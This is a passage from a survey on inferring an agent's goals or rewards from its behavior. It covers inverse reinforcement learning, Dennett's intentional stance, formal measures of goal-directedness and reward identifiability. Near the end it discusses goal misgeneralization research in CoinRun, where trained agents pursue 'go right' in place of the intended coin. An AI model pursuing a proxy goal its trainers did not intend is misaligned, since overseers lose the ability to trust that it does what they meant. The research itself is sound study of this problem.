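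*The Specification Trap* (2025) puts Hume's gap at that later point, objecting that inverse reinforcement learning treats descriptive facts about human behavior as a standard for what a machine should do. It also questions whether a reward function always exists, because some values may be incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale. That would be a different problem from the one Armstrong and Mindermann raise, since they assume that a true reward function exists.

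### Proposals for the missing assumptions

Armstrong proposed in 2020 to start with a few labelled examples, such as "the anchoring bias is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational". In his optimistic scenario, these are enough for a program to understand psychology papers and novels, from which it can learn the rest. In the pessimistic scenario, a few examples can't separate preferences from biases because the two are too entangled. The program then treats a psychology paper as just more human behavior, because it needs a theory of mind to understand the texts that might teach it one. The commenter Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people discount the future more in their actions than in their stated preferences, so part of the difference may be bias. This comparison reduces the number of labels needed, but someone still has to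 judge whether people's actions or their stated preferences are closer to what they actually prefer.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses a larger set of labels. Schwarzer and colleagues accept that behavior alone can't settle the reward, and they train a network on examples of behavior paired with the true rewards. The network learns to infer rewards from behavior without a model of the planner. It did nearly as well as possible on Shah and colleagues' benchmark, and it could infer rewards from very poor demonstrations by simulated robots. Schwarzer and colleagues proved that with enough data the method makes the best possible use of the behavior, if the behavior comes from the same source in training and in use.

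The labels now link behavior to rewards, as the planner did before. If somebody reversed the sign of every reward in the training data, the network would learn the reversed rewards just as well. For people, the researchers could assign tasks, such as picking up a block, and label the behavior with the task. They would then have to assume that people pursue their own goals the way they pursue assigned ones.

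Other recent work makes specific assumptions about how an agent chooses. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains some irrational behavior as sensible choices by an agent with imperfect memory. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average loss from mistakes shrinks toward zero, the observer can learn the preferred action in each state but, in general, not how the other actions compare. If the observer instead assumes that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, the error in the inferred rewards is bounded, and the bound depends on how often the agent visits each state.

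An observer can also assume the goal and infer the agent's beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that behavior can't in general determine an agent's discount factor, rewards and beliefs all at once. But it may be reasonable to assume that a serving player wants to win the game, with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. The observer can then infer from the player's choices how likely the player thinks different serves are to succeed.

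In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could influence people to express preferences the way a preference model assumes, rather than looking for a better model of how people express them. If this works, the researchers have made the assumption about the planner true, but only for the people they influenced.

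### Whether such assumptions are normative

Most of these assumptions are not value judgments. Psychologists can study whether someone has a poor memory or makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Anyone with access to the short-sighted corridor device's program can check how far ahead it looks without deciding whether it ought to look further.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example that supports this. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob is playing as if he has that pair. Alice calls instead of folding, so the hands are compared. Her call fits two reward functions that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he will probably win.

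They then give two possible programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50 percent. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below 50 percent. Someone who could read the program would know what she wants, if its variable names mean what they appear to mean. That is a serious condition, especially for a brain, which has no named variables. But the assumption that a certain signal in Alice's brain represents her chance of winning is a claim about what the signal does, not a judgment about what is good for Alice or what she ought to want.

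The word "normative" fits better when the observer has to separate preferences from mistakes. Suppose we know exactly how and why seeing a high number changes what a shopper will pay for chocolate. Armstrong argues that this anchoring bias is formally very close to a taste. We could say that she values chocolate more after seeing a high number, just as she does when she is hungry, or that the number leads her to overpay. Whether she would want her money back once she understood the effect is a fact about her, and if she would, we can call the extra payment a mistake by her own standards. But her answer may depend on how we ask her, and to decide which answer counts, we need a view about what makes a judgment good.

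Economists face this choice when they use people's behavior to decide what would make those people better off. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a reward function learned from people's choices should not be used to judge their welfare unless it has a structural interpretation, meaning roughly that it describes the preferences that produced the choices. Even with a correct description of those preferences, economists would still have to decide whether to count the ones created by advertising.

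Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a more extreme case in which a machine changes someone's behavior by propaganda, drugs or brain surgery. In one compatible pair, she is still rational and has a new reward function, while in another, her reward function is unchanged and the machine has made her unable to pursue it. They define overriding a person's reward function as putting her in a situation where her behavior leads to high regret by that function, so the machine has overridden hers only under the second pair. If her old aims come back when the drug wears off, that is some evidence for the second pair. If the surgeon has removed every trace of them, a complete description of her brain will show what drives her now, but deciding whether other people should go by her old aims or her new ones requires a value judgment.

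## The view that a goal is real where it makes behavior predictable

Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that a person has a true reward function and asked whether an observer could find it. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett would have questioned that assumption. On his account, having a goal is just behaving in a way that others can reliably predict by assuming that goal. He defended this view from his 1971 essay "Intentional Systems" onwards. He wrote mostly about beliefs, but he treated desires and goals the same way.

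### Three ways to predict a system

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what a system will do. In the *physical stance*, we work from the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the *design stance*, we assume that the system will work as designed. For example, we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the *intentional stance*, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act to get what it wants.

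The predictions don't have to be exact. A chess player usually has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering. If we assume that she wants to win, we can set the rest aside without knowing anything about her brain.

Dennett held that any system whose behavior people can predict reliably and extensively in this way really has beliefs and desires. He didn't draw a sharp line below people and animals, and he thought the strategy worked a little even for thermostats, apple trees and lightning. An electrician had told him, for example, that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground.

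### The lectern that wants to stay where it is

Dennett saw that if a goal is real wherever it makes behavior predictable, then anything at all might have goals. He suggested that the lectern in his lecture room could believe that it stands at the center of the civilized world and want above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would keep still, as the lectern does.

He replied that the description doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict. We knew the lectern would do nothing, and we chose a belief and a desire to match. With a chess computer, we don't know the next move, and assuming the computer wants to win helps us predict it. Fernandez later objected to the twitching robot's utility function on the same grounds.

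As it stands, though, Dennett's reply depends on what a particular person already knows. A visitor who had never seen furniture would learn something from hearing that the lectern wants to stay put, but she would learn just as much from the shorter statement that it will stay put. So the goal adds nothing to the prediction even for her, and we can show this by comparing the lengths of the two descriptions, without asking what anyone knows.

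### Patterns as short descriptions

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) made this comparison his test. He printed six pictures of 900 dots each, all showing the same five black bars with different amounts of random noise. Listing a picture's dots one by one always takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, describing the bars and then listing the exceptions takes fewer. In the noisiest picture, there are so many exceptions that this saves nothing. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

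Dennett argued that a method of description has to cover every picture that might come up, which rules out naming the pictures A to F and sending a single letter. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible pictures, so their names would need 900 bits too.

This gives a precise answer to someone who invents a goal for every policy. Specifying one of the 27 policies in the three-cell corridor takes log₂ 27, or about 4.8 bits, and so does specifying one of 27 goals invented to match them. If the only candidate goals are being in cell 1, cell 2 or cell 3, specifying the goal takes 1.6 bits, plus one more to say which of two equally good presses the device makes at the wall. This description is shorter, but it works only for the five policies that one of these goals explains.

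Dennett's main example of a large saving in computation is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. A cell with exactly two neighbors on stays as it is, a cell with three is on at the next step, and any other cell is off. Mathematicians have shown that patterns in this grid could form a general-purpose computer, which could play chess. Predicting its next move from the rule would require tracking a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. Someone who knew it was playing chess could just look for its best move. This prediction might be wrong, because the program may play badly, whereas the rule never fails.

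The whole grid is visible, so an observer who says that the configuration is trying to win isn't guessing about anything hidden. Dennett thought the same was true when we ascribe goals to people. He compared beliefs to centers of gravity, which physicists have good reason to talk about even though nobody can find one by cutting an object open.

### Why two descriptions may tie

The choice of pattern still depends on the observer's interests. Dennett imagined two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern that is often wrong, and Brown uses a complicated one that is seldom wrong but takes longer to calculate. Suppose Jones makes ten even bets of $1 a day and wins 75 percent of them, while Brown has time for only five and wins 95 percent. Jones gains $5 a day on average and Brown $4.50. Brown's pattern is more accurate, but Jones can hardly be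 imagining his if it makes him money. By contrast, Dennett remarked, nobody has ever got rich by betting on astrology.

Dennett called patterns objective because an observer can't make a bad one work. He wrote that "the decision to adopt the intentional stance is free", but that how well it succeeds is not up to the person who adopts it.

Dennett also accepted that conflicting interpretations of a person can be equally good. Jones and Brown might ascribe different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella and make different predictions about her, even about whether she will kill herself. Each may be right in some of the cases where they disagree, with no regularity in these successes that would let either improve his account. Dennett held that both patterns would then be equally real and that no deeper fact would settle which one gives Ella's actual beliefs. Each man can treat his own mistakes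 as noise, even in important cases. This doesn't save an interpretation that needs one far-fetched excuse after another.

The corridor device's two obvious goals are not yet a tie of this kind, because a fourth cell would separate them.

Dennett thought that rival accounts of a complicated system's goal would rarely remain tied. The control mechanism of a simple thermostat would work equally well attached to a water tank or a train, so its internal states have as much to do with water levels or speed as with temperature. If engineers enable it to see when people are shivering, give it some knowledge of geography and let it shop for fuel, each addition makes it harder to find anything the system could be doing other than heating a room.

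### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison of stances into a calculation. A *device*, in their terms, is a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* is a goal together with a planner that pursues it. Let M_d be the probability of the observed behavior averaged over all candidate devices, and M_g the same average over all candidate agents. If the two kinds of description are equally probable to begin with, then

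P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They tested this with a triangle that moved around a maze containing four colored balloons. The only candidate goals were to reach one of the balloons. Described as an agent, the triangle took one of the best moves toward its goal, except for an unknown proportion of mistakes. Described as a device, it reacted to its own last move and whatever was in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules even without noise. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each kind of description assigned to the triangle's path. Lower is better, and a difference of 1 means the probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7.

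| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Toward one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 92.1 |

The straight path is over 900 times more probable under the agent description than under the device description. The random moves are hard to predict under either description, and the triangle that makes them has a 92 percent probability of being a device.

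In the last row, the device description is much better than the agent description. But when Orseau and colleagues added agents that can change their goal on the way, the agent's figure fell from 92.1 to 30.3, and the agent description became the better one. Only the list of candidates had changed, not the path.

We can see the same dependence in a corridor of ten cells, where each candidate goal is to be in a particular cell. The machine starts in cell 1, presses Right nine times and then presses Stay. Suppose a device can have any probabilities for the three presses in each cell, all equally likely beforehand. It then produces this behavior with a probability of (1/3)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049. An agent that wants to be in cell 10 and has an unknown error rate produces it with a probability of 1/22, and the average over all ten goals is about 1/216. The probability that the machine is an agent is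 therefore 99.6 percent. In the original three-cell corridor, the same calculation for Right, Right and Stay gives only 65 percent, because there is less behavior for the goal to summarize.

But if devices can sense whether there is a wall on their right, a rule for two situations covers the whole corridor of ten cells, so M_d rises to 1/165 and the probability that the machine is an agent falls to 43 percent. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about thermostats, for which the rule "start heating if it is too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

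Adding a goal can raise the probability that a machine is an agent. Suppose a machine in the three-cell corridor goes back and forth between cells 1 and 2 for ten presses. With the usual three goals, the probability that it is an agent is 5 percent. If we add the goal of moving back and forth between those two cells and give it the same weight as the others, the probability rises to 91 percent.

A more principled approach would be to allow every goal and every device that a computer program can represent, and give shorter programs more weight. Orseau and colleagues considered this, but an agent is also a program, so one can always rewrite it as a device by adding a fixed amount of code. They therefore considered penalizing devices for running time as well. That could make everything look like an agent, so they suggested counting the length of each goal twice to compensate. The behavior doesn't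 determine that factor of two. They are open about this, calling their definition of agency "relative" in the subtitle and describing the result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, asked how far the assumption of a goal improves on guessing at random. They take a utility function U and consider maximum entropy planners, each of which reaches some average utility but is otherwise as random as possible. They then choose the planner that best predicts the policy. If q is the probability that this planner gives to the action taken, and n is the number of available actions, the score is the average over the system's behavior of

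Σ (ln q − ln 1/n),

summed over all its decisions. They call it *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. In their example, a mouse can go toward some cheese or away from it. If it always goes toward the cheese, the score is ln 2, or 0.69. If it does so 80 percent of the time, the score is 0.19, and if it chooses at random, the score is 0.

Suppose a run of the corridor device consists of three presses starting in cell 1, so there are 27 possible runs. If the best planner for a goal gives the actual run (Right, Right, Stay) probability p, the goal's score is ln(27p).

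| Goal | p | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Being in cell 3 | 1/2 | 2.60 |
| As far to the right as possible | 1/2 | 2.60 |
| Being in cell 1 | 1/5 | 1.69 |
| Being in cell 2 | 1/27 | 0 |
| Making the recorded presses | 1 | 3.30 |

The two obvious goals get the same score. The goal of being in cell 2 scores zero because the device ends one of its three steps there, which is also the average for random presses. The goal of being in cell 1 scores well because the device reliably avoids cell 1, and the measure gives the lowest possible total the same score as the highest. The measure therefore can't distinguish seeking from avoiding. MacDermott and colleagues mention that giving a minus sign to policies that do worse than chance could fix this.

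The tailor-made goal in the last row has the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy has the maximum score with respect to its own actions, and conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs would not be very insightful. They avoid the problem by choosing which variables the goal may concern. If rewards can depend only on the cell, a device that presses Right, Left and Right scores at most about 0.95, so the measure distinguishes it from the corridor device. If rewards can also depend on the step number, a goal can reward being in cell 2, then cell 1, then cell 2, and the score is again 3.30.

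Their experiments used a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top row and wind that sometimes blows the player toward it. They calculated the best policy for goals of one to four squares and scored it twice, once with the task's own rewards and once with the best rewards a neural network could find.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the task's rewards | Score for the best rewards found |
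|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is usually weaker evidence that the player was aiming for it. The last column stays high because the player always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicts its moves better than the task's own reward does. By this measure, a player that maximizes the task's rewards is more goal-directed toward the nearest squares than toward the task's full goal. The method guarantees only a lower bound, and in the first row the best rewards found score lower than the task's own, presumably because the network missed a better answer.

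In another experiment, the player made occasional random moves. With a random-move setting of 0.1, the task's rewards scored only 2.4, while rewards the network found scored 26.1. This is probably because a maximum entropy planner rarely makes serious mistakes, whereas this player was as likely to step toward the cliff as to make a harmless detour. If so, the measure also depends on the assumed planner.

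### Kosoy's comparison of goals with policies

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a definition that doesn't need a short list of goals. Any utility function is allowed, but complicated ones count against the claim that the system has a goal. Let C stand for complexity. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is a utility function U such that every policy π′ that does at least as well by U satisfies

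C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D + g.

D is a penalty for assuming that the agent has unusual beliefs about its environment. The goal must be much simpler than anything that achieves it equally well.

The policy itself is one of the policies that do as well, so g can't be larger than C(π) − C(U) − D. A utility function that only rewards the policy's own actions had the top score under the previous measure. For that function, C(U) is about the same as C(π), so g is close to zero.

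However, g is also close to zero for the corridor device, however long the corridor is, because "always press Right" gets just as much reward as the recorded policy and is about as short as "be in the last cell". Orseau and colleagues' method gave the same presses in a ten-cell corridor a 99.6 percent probability of agency when devices had no wall sensor. The two calculations don't contradict each other, because they compare the goal with different alternatives. Kosoy's definition is intended for cases more like chess, where the rules fit on a page but a policy that wins as often as the recorded one is far more complicated. Even there, a short program could play perfectly by searching every possible game, so C has to include computing time as well as length. The behavior doesn't determine how much weight to give each, so we have to choose that too.

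### The objection that prediction is only evidence

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held a stronger form of realism. He thought that beliefs and desires are structures in the brain, and that everyday psychology works because it detects them despite a lot of noise. On this view, successful prediction is only evidence of a goal. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quoted Dennett's summary of an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, only useful ways of talking. That summary casts doubt on Dennett's realism.

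Dennett replied with more pictures of black bars. He had made the earlier ones by printing perfect bars and adding noise. For the new ones, he scattered dots more densely in some places than in others, then repeatedly picked a small group of dots at random and gave them all the color of the group's majority. Edges appeared, although the program contained no perfect bars. He argued that the orderly behavior we describe with beliefs and desires could similarly come from many small processes, none of which looks like a belief. Evolution and learning favor systems that follow good rules, but the rules don't need to be written down inside those systems, just as the principles of aerodynamics don't need to be written down in a bird's wing.

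This shows that Fodor's explanation isn't the only possible one, which is all that Dennett claimed. It doesn't show that goals consist in predictability. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays well by reacting to the position, without searching ahead. They think we are strongly inclined to say that "it wants to win", since the alternative description is a huge list of numbers. Fodor could say that whether the network has that goal depends on whether anything inside it represents winning. Dennett would say that we learn from the answer how the network pursues the goal.

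The formal measures are easier to understand on Fodor's view. MacDermott and colleagues say that their score measures the evidence a set of variables provides, and that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. If someone forgets to record the variable that a system's goal concerns, the score will be low, but it would be odd to conclude that the system has no goal. Dennett can agree, because his test is whether a short description exists, not whether anyone has found it. But his test then has to apply to everything the system does or would do, and a score calculated from a few variables can only estimate the result.

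### The objection that "cheaper" means cheaper for someone

An observer-relativist will object that a description saves effort only for somebody with limited powers of calculation. The philosopher Robert Nozick put this to Dennett by imagining Martians who can predict everything we do from the motions of our particles. They don't need to think of us as having goals, so it seems that we have them only for observers as limited as ourselves. Jonathan Bennett similarly asked, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, why we shouldn't always prefer chemical explanations, since they go deeper and can be more precise. One possible answer is that we often don't know the chemistry, but that would make goals a stopgap.

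Dennett answered that the Martians could predict everything that happened without knowing which differences mattered. Suppose they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as she orders 500 shares of General Motors. She could have placed the order in countless other ways, by different movements or through a different person, with the same effect on the market. The Martians could make their predictions without noticing this. This is a good reply to Nozick, and it also answers Bennett's question, because adding chemical detail to the description of one phone call doesn't reveal what all the possible calls have in common.

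The saving need not have a single correct measure, because its size depends on the language of the description, as Kolmogorov complexity does. In the three-cell corridor, a goal saves about two bits, which a change of language can easily eliminate. For a person we have known for years, the saving is so large that any reasonable language would show it. The relativist's objection is therefore strongest for the simple machines that philosophers like to use as examples.

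Millhouse (2021) thought Dennett had left it unclear how much of a realist he was, and proposed a stricter test. Under this test, a physical system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can compute a faithful interpretation of the system as having it. This excludes interpretations that supply the pattern themselves. For example, someone could claim that the ripples on a pond are playing chess, using a codebook that assigns a move to each ripple. The codebook would have to be as long as the game, whereas a few rules are enough to read a chess computer's moves from its screen.

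## Whether watching a system in new environments singles out its goal

Suppose somebody swaps the wires to the corridor device's motors, so that pressing Right moves it left and pressing Left moves it right. Before the swap, the goal of being in cell 3 fitted the device as well as the goal of making the presses in its program (Right in cells 1 and 2, Stay in cell 3). A device with the first goal that knows about the swap will now press Left in cells 1 and 2 and end up in cell 3 as before. A device with the second goal will still press Right in those cells, so if it starts in either of them, it will end up in cell 1, pushing against the wall.

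For Dennett, we have good reason to say that a device that reaches cell 3 both times wants to be there, because that description let us predict its presses before we saw them. Someone who allows any utility function can describe either device as a maximizer afterwards, but could not have predicted which buttons it would press. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that we can't learn about the goal from either result unless we know how the device turns goals into presses.

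The swap doesn't separate every pair of goals. The rewards (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 2) and (5, 0, 10) all lead to Left, Left and Stay, since they depend on the cell and the swap leaves the same cells within reach. Separating them still requires a longer corridor.

### How much counterfactual behavior excludes

Shah conceded that saying a system maximizes some utility function is a substantive claim once the observer knows the system's counterfactual behavior. He didn't think this saved the argument that advanced AI would be dangerous, because that argument relies only on a future system being intelligent, not on any particular counterfactual behavior.

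We can count how much the claim excludes in the corridor. Suppose the reward depends only on the cell where a step ends, and no two cells are equally good places to be. Then 13 of the 27 policies in the ordinary corridor are optimal for some reward. The two corridors together allow 27 × 27 = 729 combinations of policies, but only 41 fit the claim, because the device has to move between the cells in the same way in both. A device that presses Right, Right and Stay in both corridors isn't among the 41.

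However, if the reward can also depend on the corridor, we can reward exactly the presses the device makes in each one, so some reward fits each of the 729 combinations. Inconsistent choices can be explained in the same way. Suppose a device goes to cell 3 rather than cell 2, to cell 2 rather than cell 1, and to cell 1 rather than cell 3. No reward based on the cell alone explains these choices, but someone could say that the device likes cell 1 only when the alternative is cell 3. So Shah's concession is right only if the observer counts being in cell 3 as the same outcome in different circumstances.

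### Environments that the observer designs

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) asked how much an observer could learn about an agent's reward by choosing its environments. They assumed that the agent maximizes reward perfectly, that the reward depends only on the state, and that the observer sees the agent's whole policy in each environment.

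Some ambiguities remain after every such experiment. Doubling all the rewards, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which policies are best. A reward of zero everywhere can't be ruled out either, because it fits any behavior. Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can rearrange the environment at will can resolve all other ambiguities to any accuracy short of perfect.

The procedure starts by having the agent choose between pairs of states. In each state, one action keeps the agent there and the other takes it to the other state, so its choices show which state it likes at least as much as the other. A knockout tournament of these choices finds the best state, and another finds the worst. In each remaining state, the observer then has the agent choose between staying there for good and taking a gamble between the best state and the worst. The observer changes the odds until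 the agent switches, which shows where that state lies between the two.

For a device with the rewards (5, 0, 10), cell 3 is best and cell 2 is worst. With the usual discount factor of 0.9, staying in cell 1 is worth 50. A press that leads permanently to cell 3 with probability q, and otherwise permanently to cell 2, is worth 100q. The device switches from staying to pressing at q = 0.5, so the value of cell 1 is halfway between those of the other two. With the rewards (0, 1, 2), cell 2 is halfway between the others, and with (0, 0, 1), cells 1 and 2 tie for worst. The procedure therefore separates three goals that behavior in the original corridor could not.

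It is also fast, because the observer can test many states at once and each trial halves the remaining range of odds. About 30 experiments would be enough to place 1,000 states to within 0.001 on a scale from worst to best.

Few people who study animals or shoppers have this much control. Amin and Singh also considered an observer who could only build walls in a maze of 10 by 10 squares, where one square had a reward of 10 and five had a reward of 1. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and method they tried misestimated some square's reward by more than 5, so one maze was not enough to reliably tell the large reward from the small ones.

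An observer might reasonably dismiss the zero reward because a device pressing buttons at random would be unlikely to keep ending up in cell 3. But this reasoning relies on an assumption about the device's planner, that it chooses at random when it has nothing to gain.

### Two environments or two discount factors

An observer who can't design environments may still see the same system in two of them. Cao and colleagues worked out when this is enough to identify the reward, for agents that maximize reward plus a bonus for randomness. They assumed that the observer knows the weight of the bonus and that the reward is the same function of state and action in both environments.

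In one environment, such an agent's policy determines its reward up to potential shaping, which adds terms that cancel along every path. Observing the agent in a second environment rules out any of these terms that don't cancel there. The two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant exactly when the only shaping terms the two environments share are those that add the same amount to every action in every state.

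The corridor and its swapped version meet this condition. Suppose the same additions to the rewards for presses were a shaping term in both, with potentials Φ in the ordinary corridor and Ψ in the swapped one. Pressing Stay has the same result in both, so 0.9Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0.9Ψ(s) − Ψ(s) for every cell s, and Φ and Ψ must be equal. Pressing Right in cell 1 leads to cell 2 in the ordinary corridor but leaves the device in cell 1 in the swapped one, so

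0.9Φ(2) − Φ(1) = 0.9Φ(1) − Φ(1),

and therefore Φ(2) = Φ(1). Pressing Right in cell 2 leads to cell 3 in one corridor and to cell 1 in the other, so Φ(3) = Φ(1) as well. All the potentials are equal, and the term adds the same amount to every press. For a noisy device of this kind, then, the swap fixes all nine rewards for presses, apart from a constant.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to calculate whether the condition holds using only the discount factors and the probabilities of each action's results. An observer can therefore check whether two environments will be enough before watching any behavior in them. They also proved that the condition is necessary. In 100 trials with randomly generated environments of 18 states and 5 actions, the condition held every time.

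Changing only the discount factor can also be enough. Suppose we number the states so that, in each state, all actions lead to the same number on average. The condition is that every such numbering gives all states the same number. The corridor meets this condition too, because the three presses in cell 2 lead to three different cells, which would all need the same number.

The condition fails if the state includes something the agent can't influence, such as the weather. Suppose a device's reward is higher by 5 on rainy days, whatever it does. The device can't affect the weather, so it behaves just as it would without the extra reward, in a wet climate or a dry one. Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of environments is enough to determine the reward in such a case, as long as the agent can't influence the weather in any of them.

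An observer may still be able to predict behavior. Rolland and colleagues studied an agent in a maze where wind pushed it about. Watching it under four different winds did not determine its reward, but the reward they inferred still gave the right policy under a new wind. They proved that every reward that fits the old environments gives the best policy in a new one if and only if watching the agent there would not narrow down the possible rewards any further.

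Narrowing the candidate rewards beforehand also helps. In a model of a firm whose productivity varies by chance, behavior in two environments wasn't enough to determine the reward until the researchers assumed that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, existing capital and investment).

These results rule out potential shaping only because they assume that the reward doesn't depend on the action's outcome. If it can, shaping preserves the best policies in every environment, and only changing the discount factor can reveal it.

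Both results also assume that the reward stays the same while the environment changes. That is plausible for a device with rewired motors, but a person who moves to another country may change her tastes.

### An agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran a similar experiment on programs that had learned to play video games. In one game, CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels and rewarded it only for getting the coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" fitted the training equally well.

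They then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. To test whether it was heading for the wall there, they made the wall passable. The agent went through all 114 times it got that far, which fits "go right" better than "go to the wall".

In *CoinRun*, an agent can often get the coin just by going right. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, but a program that moved, jumped or dropped to the right at random got it in 55.50 percent. They thought the trained agent probably did slightly better because it had learned to avoid hazards. They also saw it jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in view behind it. Without the random program's score,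 59 percent might have looked like evidence that the agent wanted the coin.

More varied training largely prevents the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that when the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of a training level, the agent learned to get coins anywhere.

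Armstrong and colleagues instead used a method owned by their company, Aligned AI. It produced two candidate rewards from unlabeled images of the new levels, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could then choose between two pictures showing what each would reward. After that choice, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels, compared with 65.42 percent when it pursued the average of the two rewards. These are a company's results for its own product, but they illustrate how new environments can reveal two possible goals without revealing which one the trainers intended.

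A system that fails in a new environment may have broken down rather than pursued a different goal. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues used Orseau and colleagues' method for estimating whether behavior comes from an agent or a device. They tested it on artificial paths through a grid. The method assigned a 99.99 percent probability of coming from an agent to paths that led reliably to the goal's old position, and 7 percent to paths that wandered at random unless they happened to cross a memorized route.

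Evidence from inside a system can also help identify its goal, but it may not agree with the behavior. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose its moves and another that estimated its future reward. The estimate was highest just before the wall, yet the agent passed through the wall and kept going. So its reward estimates seemed to fit a goal of reaching the wall, while its moves fit a goal of going right.

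### Beliefs that make up for goals

Alternatively, the agent may want coins but fail to go for one because it doesn't recognize it in an unfamiliar place, a possibility Langosco and colleagues themselves mention. The swapped motors raise the same problem. A device that wants to be in cell 3 but doesn't know about the swap still presses Right and ends up in cell 1, just like a device that is rewarded for its programmed presses. If the device keeps pushing against the wall for a thousand steps, ignorance becomes less plausible, but only if we assume the device can learn from what happens to it.

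The problem extends beyond ignorance. In *State-Dependent Utilities*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) pointed out that even consistent choices among bets don't determine a person's probabilities unless we assume something about her utilities. A utility is *state-dependent* if the same prize is worth more in some circumstances than in others.

For example, an umbrella seller is indifferent between a ticket that pays $30 if it rains tomorrow and a ticket that pays $10 if it stays dry. She may think the chance of rain is 25 percent and value a dollar equally in any weather. Or she may think the chance is 50 percent and value a dollar three times as much on a dry day, when she sells no umbrellas.

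| Explanation | Ticket for rain | Ticket for dry weather |
|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of rain, equal value | 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 | 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 |
| 50% chance of rain, triple value when dry | 0.5 × 30 = 15 | 0.5 × 10 × 3 = 15 |

The two explanations agree about every other bet on the weather too. If p(s) is the probability of circumstance s and u(s, x) is the utility of prize x in that circumstance, then

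p(s) u(s, x) = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] u(s, x).

So we can replace the probabilities p with any others, q, that are zero for the same circumstances, as long as we adjust the utilities to compensate.

Giving her new information doesn't help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose she hears a forecast that is twice as likely before a rainy day as before a dry one. By Bayes' rule, the chance of rain rises from 25 to 40 percent under the first explanation and from 50 to 67 percent under the second. The ticket for rain is then worth 12 and the other ticket 6 under the first explanation, compared with 20 and 10 under the second, so the ticket for rain is worth twice as much to her under both.

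Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that a prize is worth the same whatever happens, which is often reasonable for small sums. The problem is also harmless if she knows for certain that it will rain, because the value of a dollar on a dry day then doesn't affect her choices. This is why the experiment with the motors works so well on a device that knows about the swap. But somebody has to establish that it knows, for instance by reading its program or checking that its sensors register which way it moves.

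### New environments and an unknown planner

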